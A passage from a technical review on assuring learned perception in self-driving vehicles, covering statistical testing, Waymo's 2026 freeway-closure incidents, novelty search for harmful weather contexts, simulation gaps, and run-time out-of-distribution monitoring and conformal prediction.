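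For the earlier target of one failure per million hours, the least favourable prior places the 90% exactly at one failure per ten million hours and the other 10% just above the target. After T failure-free hours, the odds that the system meets the target are 9 × e^(0.0000009T) to 1. For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 830,000 hours instead of three million. If the assessor's initial confidence were only 50%, the requirement would be about 3.3 million hours, so the prior knowledge would not shorten the test.

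The result therefore depends on the grounds for the 90%. Dong and colleagues admit that earlier Bayesian work on self-driving cars, some of it their own, did not discuss where such knowledge would come from. For a trained detector, it cannot come from reading the code. A conservative prior does not help if the test hours come from the wrong contexts, because the formula treats each hour of testing as typical of future hours.

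### When the mix of contexts changes

Suppose the vehicle has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each trip in ordinary contexts and a 1 in 100 chance in a rare context such as thick fog. Fog makes up 0.01% of test trips but 1% of trips in real use.

- In tests, the overall failure probability is 0.9999 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.01, or about 0.000011.
- In use, it is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.00011.

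The vehicle is now ten times as likely to fail as it was in testing, although its software has not changed. Fog causes about 91% of the failures, compared with 9% in testing. Even if the developers eliminated every failure in ordinary contexts, the probability of failure in real use would fall only from 0.00011 to 0.0001.

Testing would probably not reveal the problem, because a campaign of 100,000 trips includes about ten in fog, and there is a 90% chance that all ten go well. Testing fog separately would be much better. With 300 trips in fog, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. The developers could then estimate a failure probability for each context and weight the estimates by the operational profile, which they could update whenever the mix of contexts changed.

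There is also a limit to how much a changed mix of contexts can raise the failure probability. If no context is more than k times as common in use as in tests, the failure probability in use cannot be more than k times the probability in tests. Fog is 100 times as common in use here, so the developers could have known that the failure probability would rise at most a hundredfold. The limit is of little use when k is large, and if a context is missing from the tests, k is infinite and there is no limit.

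### Weighting robustness by use

Dong and colleagues take the idea of separate contexts down to very small regions of the input space. Their measure is the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input, and they estimate it in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Use operational data to estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
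3. Sample inputs within each cell and measure how often the classifier is wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the products.

The first step relies on the observation that, in real image collections, images of different classes lie at least a minimum distance apart. The third step measures robustness to small changes against the correct label, because measuring consistency alone would give a perfect score to a useless classifier that labels every image "dog".

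In a small demonstration, the inputs are points on a square, which the researchers divide into 62,500 cells. The average error over all cells is 0.30%. Weighting by the profile raises it to 0.49%, because inputs are most common near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier also makes most of its mistakes.

The ordinary test error on the same problem is 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell average to a robust model. But if the test points came from the same profile, the test error should estimate the same probability as the weighted estimate. The difference may come from how the method labels cells that contain no data. It assigns each one the label the classifier predicts most often there, so a cell that the classifier gets entirely wrong counts as entirely right. Chance could also contribute if the test set was small.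 Unless the column headed "variance" actually contains standard deviations, the published upper bound of 0.4899% is too low, because the paper's formula gives about 0.88% with the printed variance.

Photographs have far too many dimensions for a complete set of cells, so the researchers train a network to compress each image into a few numbers. They then estimate the profile from the compressed images and test only a random sample of cells.

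Dong and colleagues' main case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment in a tank. Its detector has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the robot's docking cage. A hazard analysis traces how a wrong label could cause the robot to come too close to the equipment, and a fault tree connects the probability of a wrong label to the probability of this happening. In principle, one can then derive a target for the detector from the acceptable risk for the whole robot. They suggest basing the acceptable risk on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but note that data on this may be lacking.

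The researchers compress the robot's images to eight numbers each. They then compare ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network. Adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of a wrong label. But in a second study, with a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, it reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that measuring only robustness would have missed. The researchers in that study warn that so large a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

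The method makes the role of the profile explicit, but it cannot derive a profile of real use from data that do not represent it. Its basic version assumes that the dataset is representative, which Dong and colleagues say may not hold in practice. If the vehicle's developers fitted a profile to their clear-weather images, fog would receive almost no weight, and failures in fog would hardly affect the result. Compression could make this worse, because in the underwater study it preserved the objects but blurred the background, which on a road would include the fog.

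### What "all contexts" can mean

Taken literally, "all contexts" includes every situation that could physically occur. Vehicles that can drive without human input under all conditions do not yet exist, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary by an American road-safety institute.

A narrower reading is "all contexts in the operational design domain". This helps because a developer can exclude snow or freeways, but any domain described in words still contains an unlimited number of situations. "City streets in light rain" includes a street with a burst water main and a street with a parade. A developer can also shrink the domain after deployment, which removes situations from the claim without showing that the cars can handle them. NHTSA records that Waymo did this as an interim remedy for the flooding fault, updating its maps and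 putting tighter weather limits on where its cars operate.

A third, statistical reading is that the system behaves acceptably on all but a small, stated fraction of trips. Testing can support this if the test trips represent real use. It can also be used to estimate how often new contexts will arise. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as the proportion of past observations whose type has occurred exactly once. If 20 types of context have each occurred once in 10,000 trips, about one future trip in 500 should bring a new type. The estimate depends on how finely the developers divide contexts into types, and it doesn't predict how the vehicle will behave in a new one.

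The argument for confidence holds only if the system can detect and handle whatever the tests do not cover. Testing can measure how often it will have to do this, but showing that detection and response will work in an unfamiliar context requires separate evidence.

### Waymo's miles and the freeway closures

Waymo's crash record, the largest public record of a driverless system, shows how much testing in real use can establish. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. They had about 183 injury crashes, whoever was at fault, where human drivers would have had about 1,024.

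Independent research by the IIHS supports the result. The researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. For all crashes that people would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68%. This reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. An overall figure for the fleet therefore depends on where the fleet drives.

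Waymo acknowledges several limits of its comparison. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The cities get little or no snow. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone. The analysis also pools many software releases, so it describes the service over its history more than the current version.

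Freeways are a recent addition. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, and by the following autumn allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports. The trouble with closures started in the spring:

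- **11 and 19 April 2026.** Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.
- **18 May.** The seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, changed the software and began to resume on 25 June.
- **1 October to 6 November.** Eight more incidents involved closed lanes, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.
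- **9 November.** Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that a separate incident, in which a car appeared to try to get round a police traffic break, contributed to the decision. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

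None of these entries into closed lanes caused a collision or an injury, according to Rivers and, for the spring incidents, Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. The safety analysis counts crashes, so it would not have included them even if it had covered freeways. The two records measure different requirements in different contexts, so both can be accurate. Even if all 13 spring entries had injured somebody and Waymo had added them to its total, the reduction in injury crashes would have dropped only from 82% to 81%.

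The mileage record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured people much less often than human drivers would have on the same surface streets and in the same mix of conditions. It cannot show that the cars respond acceptably to a coned-off freeway lane. The spring incidents show that they do not always do so, but this does not weaken the evidence about injuries on surface streets. The incidents also do not show how often the cars fail at closures, because NHTSA's report lists the times cars entered closures but not the number of closures they avoided.

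The dates also undermine the 3/T rule's assumption that failures are independent. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, five of them on one day and seven on another. Cars that share software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. For the same reason, a thousand cars passing one well-marked closure provide much less evidence than a thousand cars each passing a different closure.

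Waymo says it uses a safety case, not mileage, to judge whether a configuration is safe enough to release, and later uses the crash record to check that process. The freeway incidents are also evidence about the process, because the cars entered closed lanes again after two rounds of fixes.

California will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Demonstrating this through failure-free driving would be slow. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days, so even if the update had no effect, there was roughly an even chance of three days without an incident after 6 November. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, Waymo would need about 139 days without an incident at the same volume of freeway driving, and longer if incidents cluster. The order also bars the company from testing on the state's freeways,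 so much of the evidence will have to come from closed courses and simulation, where the developers choose which closures the cars encounter.

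## Searching for harmful contexts before deployment

Developers who test in simulation have to decide which contexts to simulate. Suppose the vehicle's developers want to know how well its detector works in rain and fog but have almost no such images. Collecting them is slow, and Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that fog also tends to keep people and cars off the streets, so each foggy image has fewer objects. Foggy Driving, a collection of real foggy street scenes, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

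Developers therefore often add artificial weather to clear images. They can reuse the original labels, since adding fog doesn't change where a pedestrian is. But even artificial rain has too many variations to test them all, so developers have to search for the harmful ones.

### Novelty search

Langford developed two search tools for this, Enki and Enlil, in work that led to the 2022 dissertation. Both represent a context as a short list of numbers. For rainfall, these are the angle, density and intensity of the rain and a seed for its random pattern. An image-processing function takes a clear image and the list, and returns the same scene in that rain. Enki then works as follows:

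1. Draw a first population of contexts at random.
2. Apply each context to a sample of training images, run the network on them and record its behaviour, such as its accuracy and the neurons it activates.
3. Score each context by how far this behaviour differs from the behaviour under contexts already in an archive.
4. Add the contexts that score above a threshold. If the archive is now too full, discard the lowest scorers.
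5. Choose high-scoring parents, join the first part of one list to the last part of another, nudge some of the numbers up or down, and return to step 2.

The novelty score is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours in the archive:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the new behaviour to the closest archived one, d₂ the distance to the second closest, and so on. Enki used k = 3.

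Suppose k = 2, recall is the only behaviour, and the archive has room for four contexts, with recalls of 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40. A light drizzle gives a recall of 0.86. Its nearest neighbours are 0.01 and 0.02 away, so it scores 0.015, which is below the threshold of 0.05, and it is not added. A slanting downpour gives a recall of 0.60. Its nearest neighbours, 0.80 and 0.40, are both 0.20 away, so it scores 0.20 and is added. The archive now holds one context too many, so the context with a recall of 0.85 is removed because it has the lowest score, (0.03 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.04.

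A search for the single worst case might keep returning variations of the same downpour. Novelty search doesn't look for the worst case, so its archive also includes mild failures and harmless contexts. Enki compares contexts by the behaviour they produce, not by their appearance, so two nearly identical raindrops can both stay in the archive if one hides a cyclist from the detector and the other does not. In one run, Enki started with raindrops scattered over the image and after 30 generations had settled mainly on large drops near the centre, which produced the widest range of accuracy.

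### Retraining on what Enki found

Langford tested Enki on two networks. One classified small photographs of single objects from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 91% accuracy. The other detected objects in KITTI, a set of street scenes taken from a car, with 88% recall. The artificial conditions were reduced brightness, reduced contrast, a raindrop on the lens, and all three together.

Enki's contexts were harder than random ones in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 53 percentage points lower than under random contexts for brightness, 48 for contrast, 18 for raindrops and 38 for the combination. On KITTI, recall was 3 to 7 points lower. The brightness and contrast figures need some care because the permitted range extended to black or uniformly grey images, so the search could lower the score by finding images with nothing visible in them.

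For the retraining experiment, Langford trained new networks of the same design, altering about half of the images on each pass through the training data with contexts picked at random from Enki's archive. A second set of networks was trained with random contexts instead of Enki's. To measure robustness, Langford found the context that changed the network's output most for each test image and used the inverse of that change, so a higher number means a steadier output.

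| Condition | CIFAR-10: Enki's gain over the original network | CIFAR-10: over random retraining | KITTI: over the original network | KITTI: over random retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.70 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| Contrast | 4.99 | 1.68 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| Raindrop | 2.93 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| Combination | 2.67 | 0.45 | 5.76 | 1.51 |

On CIFAR-10, training on images altered by random contexts would have supplied between two thirds and five sixths of the gain, and the search added the rest. The KITTI results are less certain. If the raindrop row is correct, random retraining made the detector less robust than no retraining, although the dissertation reports that it helped. The printed test statistics are also consistent with only two to five runs per comparison, while the text mentions at least ten.

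The outputs were steadier, and accuracy and recall on the altered images also improved. All of these tests used artificial weather from the same functions that produced the training images.

The method also works on components that are not learned. Langford tuned the throttle controller of a simulated vehicle to follow one speed signal, which cut its mean squared error on that signal by 97%. On 2,489 varied signals that Enki had found, the same settings cut the error by only 16%. Retuning with the five most novel signals included raised the reduction to 20%.

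### Enlil and rare outcomes

Enlil fills a separate archive for each kind of outcome. Langford used three outcomes: overall recall falls by more than 5%; overall recall does not fall that far, but recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%; or neither happens. For each archive, Enlil discards candidates with the wrong outcome and favours contexts that differ from those already in it. This is meant to give the behaviour oracle enough training examples of every outcome, including the rare ones.

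Random sampling is an inefficient way to fill a balanced archive. For fog on KITTI images, it produced about 19 contexts with a general loss of recall and six harmless ones for every context that affected mainly pedestrians. Enlil needed 1,691 candidates to fill a balanced archive of 1,200, while Langford projected that random sampling would need 15,285. The printed proportions alone give about 10,400, and averaging over several runs may explain the difference. Enlil's advantage depends on how rare the rarest outcome is. For lens flare on images from Waymo's public dataset, the corresponding figures were 1,409 and 24,233. For raindrops on KITTI, they were 1,428 and 2,712, less than a twofold difference.

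Nobody can use a balanced archive to estimate how often the vehicle will fail in a given condition, such as fog. A third of the archive's fog contexts cause a general loss of recall because Enlil reserves a third of the places for contexts with that effect.

### Sampling, coverage and proof

| Method | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | An estimate of the failure rate, if the samples follow the operational profile | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
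| Novelty search | That certain harmful contexts exist, and what they have in common | How often they occur and how many others exist |
| Neuron coverage | How much of the network the tests activate | Whether the network's answers are right |
| Formal verification | That no input in a defined set violates a defined property | What happens outside the set |

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. It is based on an idea from ordinary software testing, where tests cannot reveal bugs in code they never run. DeepTest, the other tool in Langford's comparison, generates images that raise coverage. But on both datasets, Langford found that darker and flatter images were harder for the network and activated fewer neurons, so a search for high coverage would tend to move away from these failures. For raindrops, coverage had no clear relation to accuracy. Zheng and colleagues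 cite other studies in which higher coverage did not necessarily reveal more faults. Zheng and colleagues would rather measure how many of the relevant objects, interactions and known hazards the tests include.

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no amount of testing can do. The engineer defines a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. The verifier then calculates, layer by layer, limits on what the network could output for anything in the set. If the final limits rule out a wrong label, the network labels every input in the set correctly. If they are too loose to decide, some verifiers split the set into smaller parts and try again.

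According to Zheng and colleagues, these methods now scale to networks of the size that such machines typically use for perception and control. Researchers have also verified an emergency braking controller together with a model of the vehicle's motion. Large foundation models are much harder to verify because they are stochastic and nobody can fully specify what they should do.

Defining the right set is difficult for the vehicle because there is no specification of a pedestrian, in fog or otherwise. A common formula for artificial fog comes close to something a verifier could use. It mixes each pixel's clear colour with the fog's colour, in proportions that depend on distance and fog density. For one clear photograph, a verifier could in principle prove that the detector still finds the pedestrian at every density up to some limit, including densities between those tested. But the proof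 would apply only to that photograph and to fog that obeys the formula.

### Artificial weather and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models that perform best in artificial bad weather also perform best in real bad weather. The models label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. Averaged over 15 kinds of artificial image damage, the correlation with performance in real bad conditions was 0.76. For snow it was 0.87, although the artificial snow looked unlike real snow to a human. For fog it was only 0.35. Performance on images with a picture of frost pasted over them correlated better with performance in real fog, at 0.68.

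A high correlation means that the ranking of models carries over, but a developer with one detector cannot predict from the correlation alone how far its recall will fall.

Mohamed and Huang tested whether retraining on artificial fog improves detection in real fog. They trained one detector on 270,000 clear images from Waymo's dataset and others on the same images with artificial fog, then tested all of them on 1,140 images of real fog. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. The detector trained on clear images scored 0.065. Those trained on artificial fog scored slightly lower, at 0.063 and 0.059, though one of them had scored 0.319 on artificial fog. The real images came from a different region and collection, so fog cannot be the only reason for the low scores, but training on artificial fog gave no advantage.

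Training on roughly 800 of the real foggy images gave a score of 0.255 on the rest of that collection. Artificial fog helped only when used for training before the real images, and only after the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. It then improved the score by at most 0.012.

More realistic-looking fog may not solve the problem. Volunteers preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog to an older version in 93% of comparisons, but detection did not measurably differ between the two. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, keeps its artificial rain and snow within the range of real images on selected measures of appearance. It acknowledges that this does not show whether the robustness rankings hold in natural weather.

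These findings weaken the case for retraining on Enki's contexts more than the case for searching. Langford suggests a use for the search that does not depend on realistic rain. Developers can put real water droplets on the lens, in the sizes and positions that the search identified, and photograph the result. The search then selects a few real tests from the very many possible.

### From a simulated drive to a real one

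When developers simulate the whole vehicle, errors in its simulated motion and surroundings can add to those in the images. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simulator that is easier than reality can hide failures and create false confidence. One that is harder, or just different, can produce failures that never happen on the road, and engineers waste time on them.

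Both happened in an experiment with a small model car. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares matching indoor tests run in four ways: in reality, in full simulation, with a real car that received only simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, where software inserted virtual objects into the real car's sensor data. The tests covered two driving systems, a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands and a system with separate modules for finding obstacles, planning and control. The table gives the number of failed runs.

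| Test | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The researchers then gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, and it completed all eight runs in reality and in simulation. Its failures in reality had therefore come from perception, which the simulator made too easy. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, similarly said that a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. If Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes partly because they failed to recognise the closures, tests with real cones on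 a closed course would be more convincing than simulated tests.

A few runs with a model car cannot show how often failures found in simulation also occur in full-sized vehicles, and the wider literature does not settle the question either. A 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported measurements of more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not establish which differences would change a test's result.

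### Conditions nobody thought of

The second big objection to Enki is that it can explore only the kinds of conditions developers have thought to include, which would be true even with a perfect simulator. Langford concedes that Enki cannot explore snow unless a developer has supplied a function that generates it. Enki can, however, find unexpected combinations of the conditions it is given, such as a raindrop that does harm only in poor light.

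Much recent work tries to automate part of the task of imagining harmful contexts. One approach, described in *SPHINX* (2026), uses simulators learned from traffic recordings, such as SceneDiffuser++, to generate the movements of many road users at once. These simulators are typically built to produce realistic traffic rather than to expose the weaknesses of a particular driving system, so a developer still has to search their output for harmful contexts. World models, which generate the sensor data itself, could make simulations look more realistic. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar driving situations, mentions Cosmos-Transfer for this purpose, but does not argue that its own results transfer directly to the road.

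Language models can write scenarios from a description. *PlannerForge* (2026) notes that most papers on language models in this kind of testing concern scenario generation. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), several language-model agents propose scenarios and revise them after observing the outcome in a simulator. The aim is to cause collisions often and quickly without producing near-copies of the same crash. Enki uses a similar idea of diversity but does not explicitly target collisions. The evaluation of *Teach-to-Crash* does not show how much of the benefit comes from dividing the work between agents and how much from the ability of the underlying models.

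Other systems build test scenarios from documents. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses language models to turn NHTSA's records of crashes involving automated vehicles into simulated tests, and found failures within a budget of 20 scenarios. SAFE, which Zheng and colleagues discuss, reconstructs crashes from written reports and road sketches. Zheng and colleagues want ordinary software to check each generated scenario for consistency and physical feasibility before anyone runs it, because a language model can plausibly describe an impossible event.

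With such sources, a developer no longer has to think of every hazard, but somebody must have recorded each one. A generator that read only crash records would have missed Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes in the spring, because none led to a crash. Traffic rules are a better source for that case. TARGET, another system that Zheng and colleagues describe, translates written traffic rules into a structured form, checks the result and builds scenarios to test whether a vehicle obeys the rules. Given a rule against entering closed lanes, such a system could generate tests even if no car had ever broken the rule.

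## Recognising at run time that a learned component cannot be trusted

The vehicle will eventually meet a context that nobody recorded or simulated, however many the developers search before deployment. The argument for confidence still holds as long as the system detects when this happens. According to Khan and colleagues, run-time monitoring is one of the main ways engineers deal with uncertainty in software-controlled machines. But monitoring an object detector is difficult because the monitor has to check the detector's output without access to the pedestrians' true positions.

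### Unfamiliar, uncertain or wrong

A monitor can look for unfamiliar input, uncertainty in the component, or wrong output. These often occur together, but each can occur alone.

| Scene | Is the input unfamiliar? | Is the detector uncertain? | Is its output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light mist, absent from the training images. The detector confidently finds the only pedestrian, who is close by. | Yes | No | No |
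| Clear day. For somebody pushing a bicycle, "pedestrian" scores 0.52 and "cyclist" 0.48, so the detector reports a pedestrian. | No | Yes | No |
| Clear day. The detector reports an empty pavement and misses somebody half hidden by a parked van, a common sight in the training images. | No | No | Yes |

Low confidence is a poor guide to missed objects. A detector attaches a confidence score to each object it reports, so a pedestrian it misses may have no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested low confidence as a warning sign for a lidar detector, using AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Low confidence reached only 0.436, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher top confidence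 score.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should detect wrong outputs instead of unfamiliar inputs. They tested two image classifiers with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Because they had added these images themselves, they could easily simulate a detector that identified every unfamiliar image perfectly. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, this detector usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed a larger share of errors and rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

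Guérin and colleagues also object that unfamiliarity has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of test images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and nobody can say at which step the images became unfamiliar. Errors are much easier to define, so *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's alarm threshold, adopts their error-based definition.

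For assurance, it is less clear whether a monitor should look for errors or for unfamiliar input. Tests before deployment measure how often the detector errs in the tested contexts. The monitor has to catch contexts where that rate no longer applies, which depends partly on how familiar the input is. Developers can also score a monitor only on errors for which they have labelled examples, and they have none from contexts that nobody foresaw. But detecting unfamiliar input is not enough either, because a vehicle that stopped in every harmless mist would be of little use.

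### Distance and reconstruction error

Out-of-distribution detection looks for input from outside the mix of conditions that the training data came from. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) sorts the methods into four families. One reinterprets the classifier's output scores, another models how densely the training data fill each region of the input space, a third uses distance, and the fourth uses reconstruction error.

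A common distance method works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features, which are the numbers in the last layer before the output.
2. Compute the mean of the features for each class, and their covariance, which describes how much they normally vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new image, compute the distance from its features to the nearest class mean, in units of normal variation.
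4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

This distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, is given by d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where z is the new image's features, μ is the class mean and Σ is the covariance. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, and a new image differs from the mean by 4 on both, it is 4 standard deviations away on the first feature but only 0.8 on the second. Then d² = 16 + 0.64 and d is about 4.1, with nearly all of the distance coming from the feature that normally varies less.

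Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train it only on familiar images. If the rebuilt image differs greatly from the original, the monitor treats the original as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues mention a system that detected abnormal rain in a simulator this way. Thick fog could be harder to detect, because an almost uniformly grey image is easy to compress and rebuild.

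Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular methods are fundamentally flawed. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, because it had never needed to tell the two apart. Detection by Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, these methods may fail to detect fog if the network was trained on clear streets, because it never needed to recognise fog to distinguish a pedestrian from a car.

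In larger networks, Li and colleagues found that measuring distance on only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the useful features differed between kinds of unfamiliar image, so developers would need to know in advance which kinds the monitor would receive.

There is some disagreement about whether uncertainty estimates are better. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, recommends the model's own uncertainty as the first choice for out-of-distribution detection. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, should be low for inputs like the training data and high for others. One way to estimate it is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Li and colleagues criticise these methods too. A network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane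 as one of them if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Several networks trained on the same images could all make this mistake and so agree with each other.

### What familiar data alone can teach

Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in some settings no algorithm can learn out-of-distribution detection, but they add that their theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

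*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines the conditions under which OOD detection can be learned. It proves that no algorithm can, in general, learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs using only familiar examples, even if the two kinds of input never overlap. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries, and the examples do not show which one is right.

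Detection becomes learnable if a gap of at least a known size separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A detector can then accept every input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Without that limit, the algorithm still succeeds with enough examples, but no number fixed in advance is enough for every case.

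For the vehicle, a gap is plausible between a clean lens and one covered in mud, but much less plausible between light mist and thick fog, because weather changes gradually. Covering the familiar region with examples is also impractical for whole images, which have far too many dimensions. Practical detectors therefore measure distance between features, so they can detect only differences that show up in those features.

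### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Suppose the developers compute a distance score for 99 familiar images that they did not use for training. When a new image arrives, the monitor ranks its score among all 100. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, every rank is equally likely, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when the new score is one of the five highest has a false-alarm rate of 5%, whatever network or score it uses. The method does not guarantee how many unfamiliar images the monitor will detect.

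This reasoning depends on the 100 images being exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely.

A related method, conformal risk control, limits the share of objects that a detector misses. The detector gives each candidate object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold, so a lower threshold means fewer missed objects but more false detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* sets the threshold in three steps:

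1. Collect n calibration images in which the true objects are known.
2. For each possible threshold, compute R, the average share of objects that the detector misses per image.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which n/(n+1) × R + 1/(n+1) is at most α, the permitted share of misses.

The term 1/(n+1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the new image. With a limit of 20%, R can be at most 19.2% for 99 calibration images and 11.1% for nine. The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most 20%, if the image is exchangeable with the calibration images. The limit applies to the average, so the detector can still miss every pedestrian in a particular image.

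Weather violates exchangeability because it persists, so a drive through fog produces thousands of foggy images in a row even if fog was rare in the calibration set. On DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog, exceeding the 20% limit. On BDD100K, a large set of road scenes, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

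Calibrating separately for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, but the detector then produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image on DAWN, and between 43 and 117 per image at night on BDD100K. Much stricter limits were impossible because the detector never found 11% to 18% of the objects at any threshold the study considered. The vehicle must also identify its current condition to pick the right threshold, and the study's attempts to estimate the weather from the camera alone failed to isolate fog. Conformal prediction therefore still needs a monitor to establish that its assumption holds.

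### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers who have proved that a system is safe under stated assumptions can monitor whether those assumptions hold. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains that a proof made before deployment does not rule out errors in operation, because nobody can check assumptions about the environment until it is determined. The perception contracts of Miao and colleagues have the same limitation, because each contract covers only certain environments.

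The monitor can itself be wrong. Sokolsky and colleagues point out that software receives its input through a library that may alter the format, so a monitor inside the software may check something other than what the assumption describes. They therefore verify before deployment that an alarm would correspond to a real violation.

The vehicle cannot directly observe whether some assumptions hold, such as a limit on the camera's error. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, handle these with probabilities:

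1. Verify the system and write the assumptions that guarantee safety as a logical formula, such as "the camera's error is below its limit and the road has enough grip".
2. Build a monitor that estimates the probability of each assumption, and calibrate it so that, for example, an assumption holds 90% of the time when its monitor's output is 0.9.
3. Combine the outputs with a function that suits the formula.

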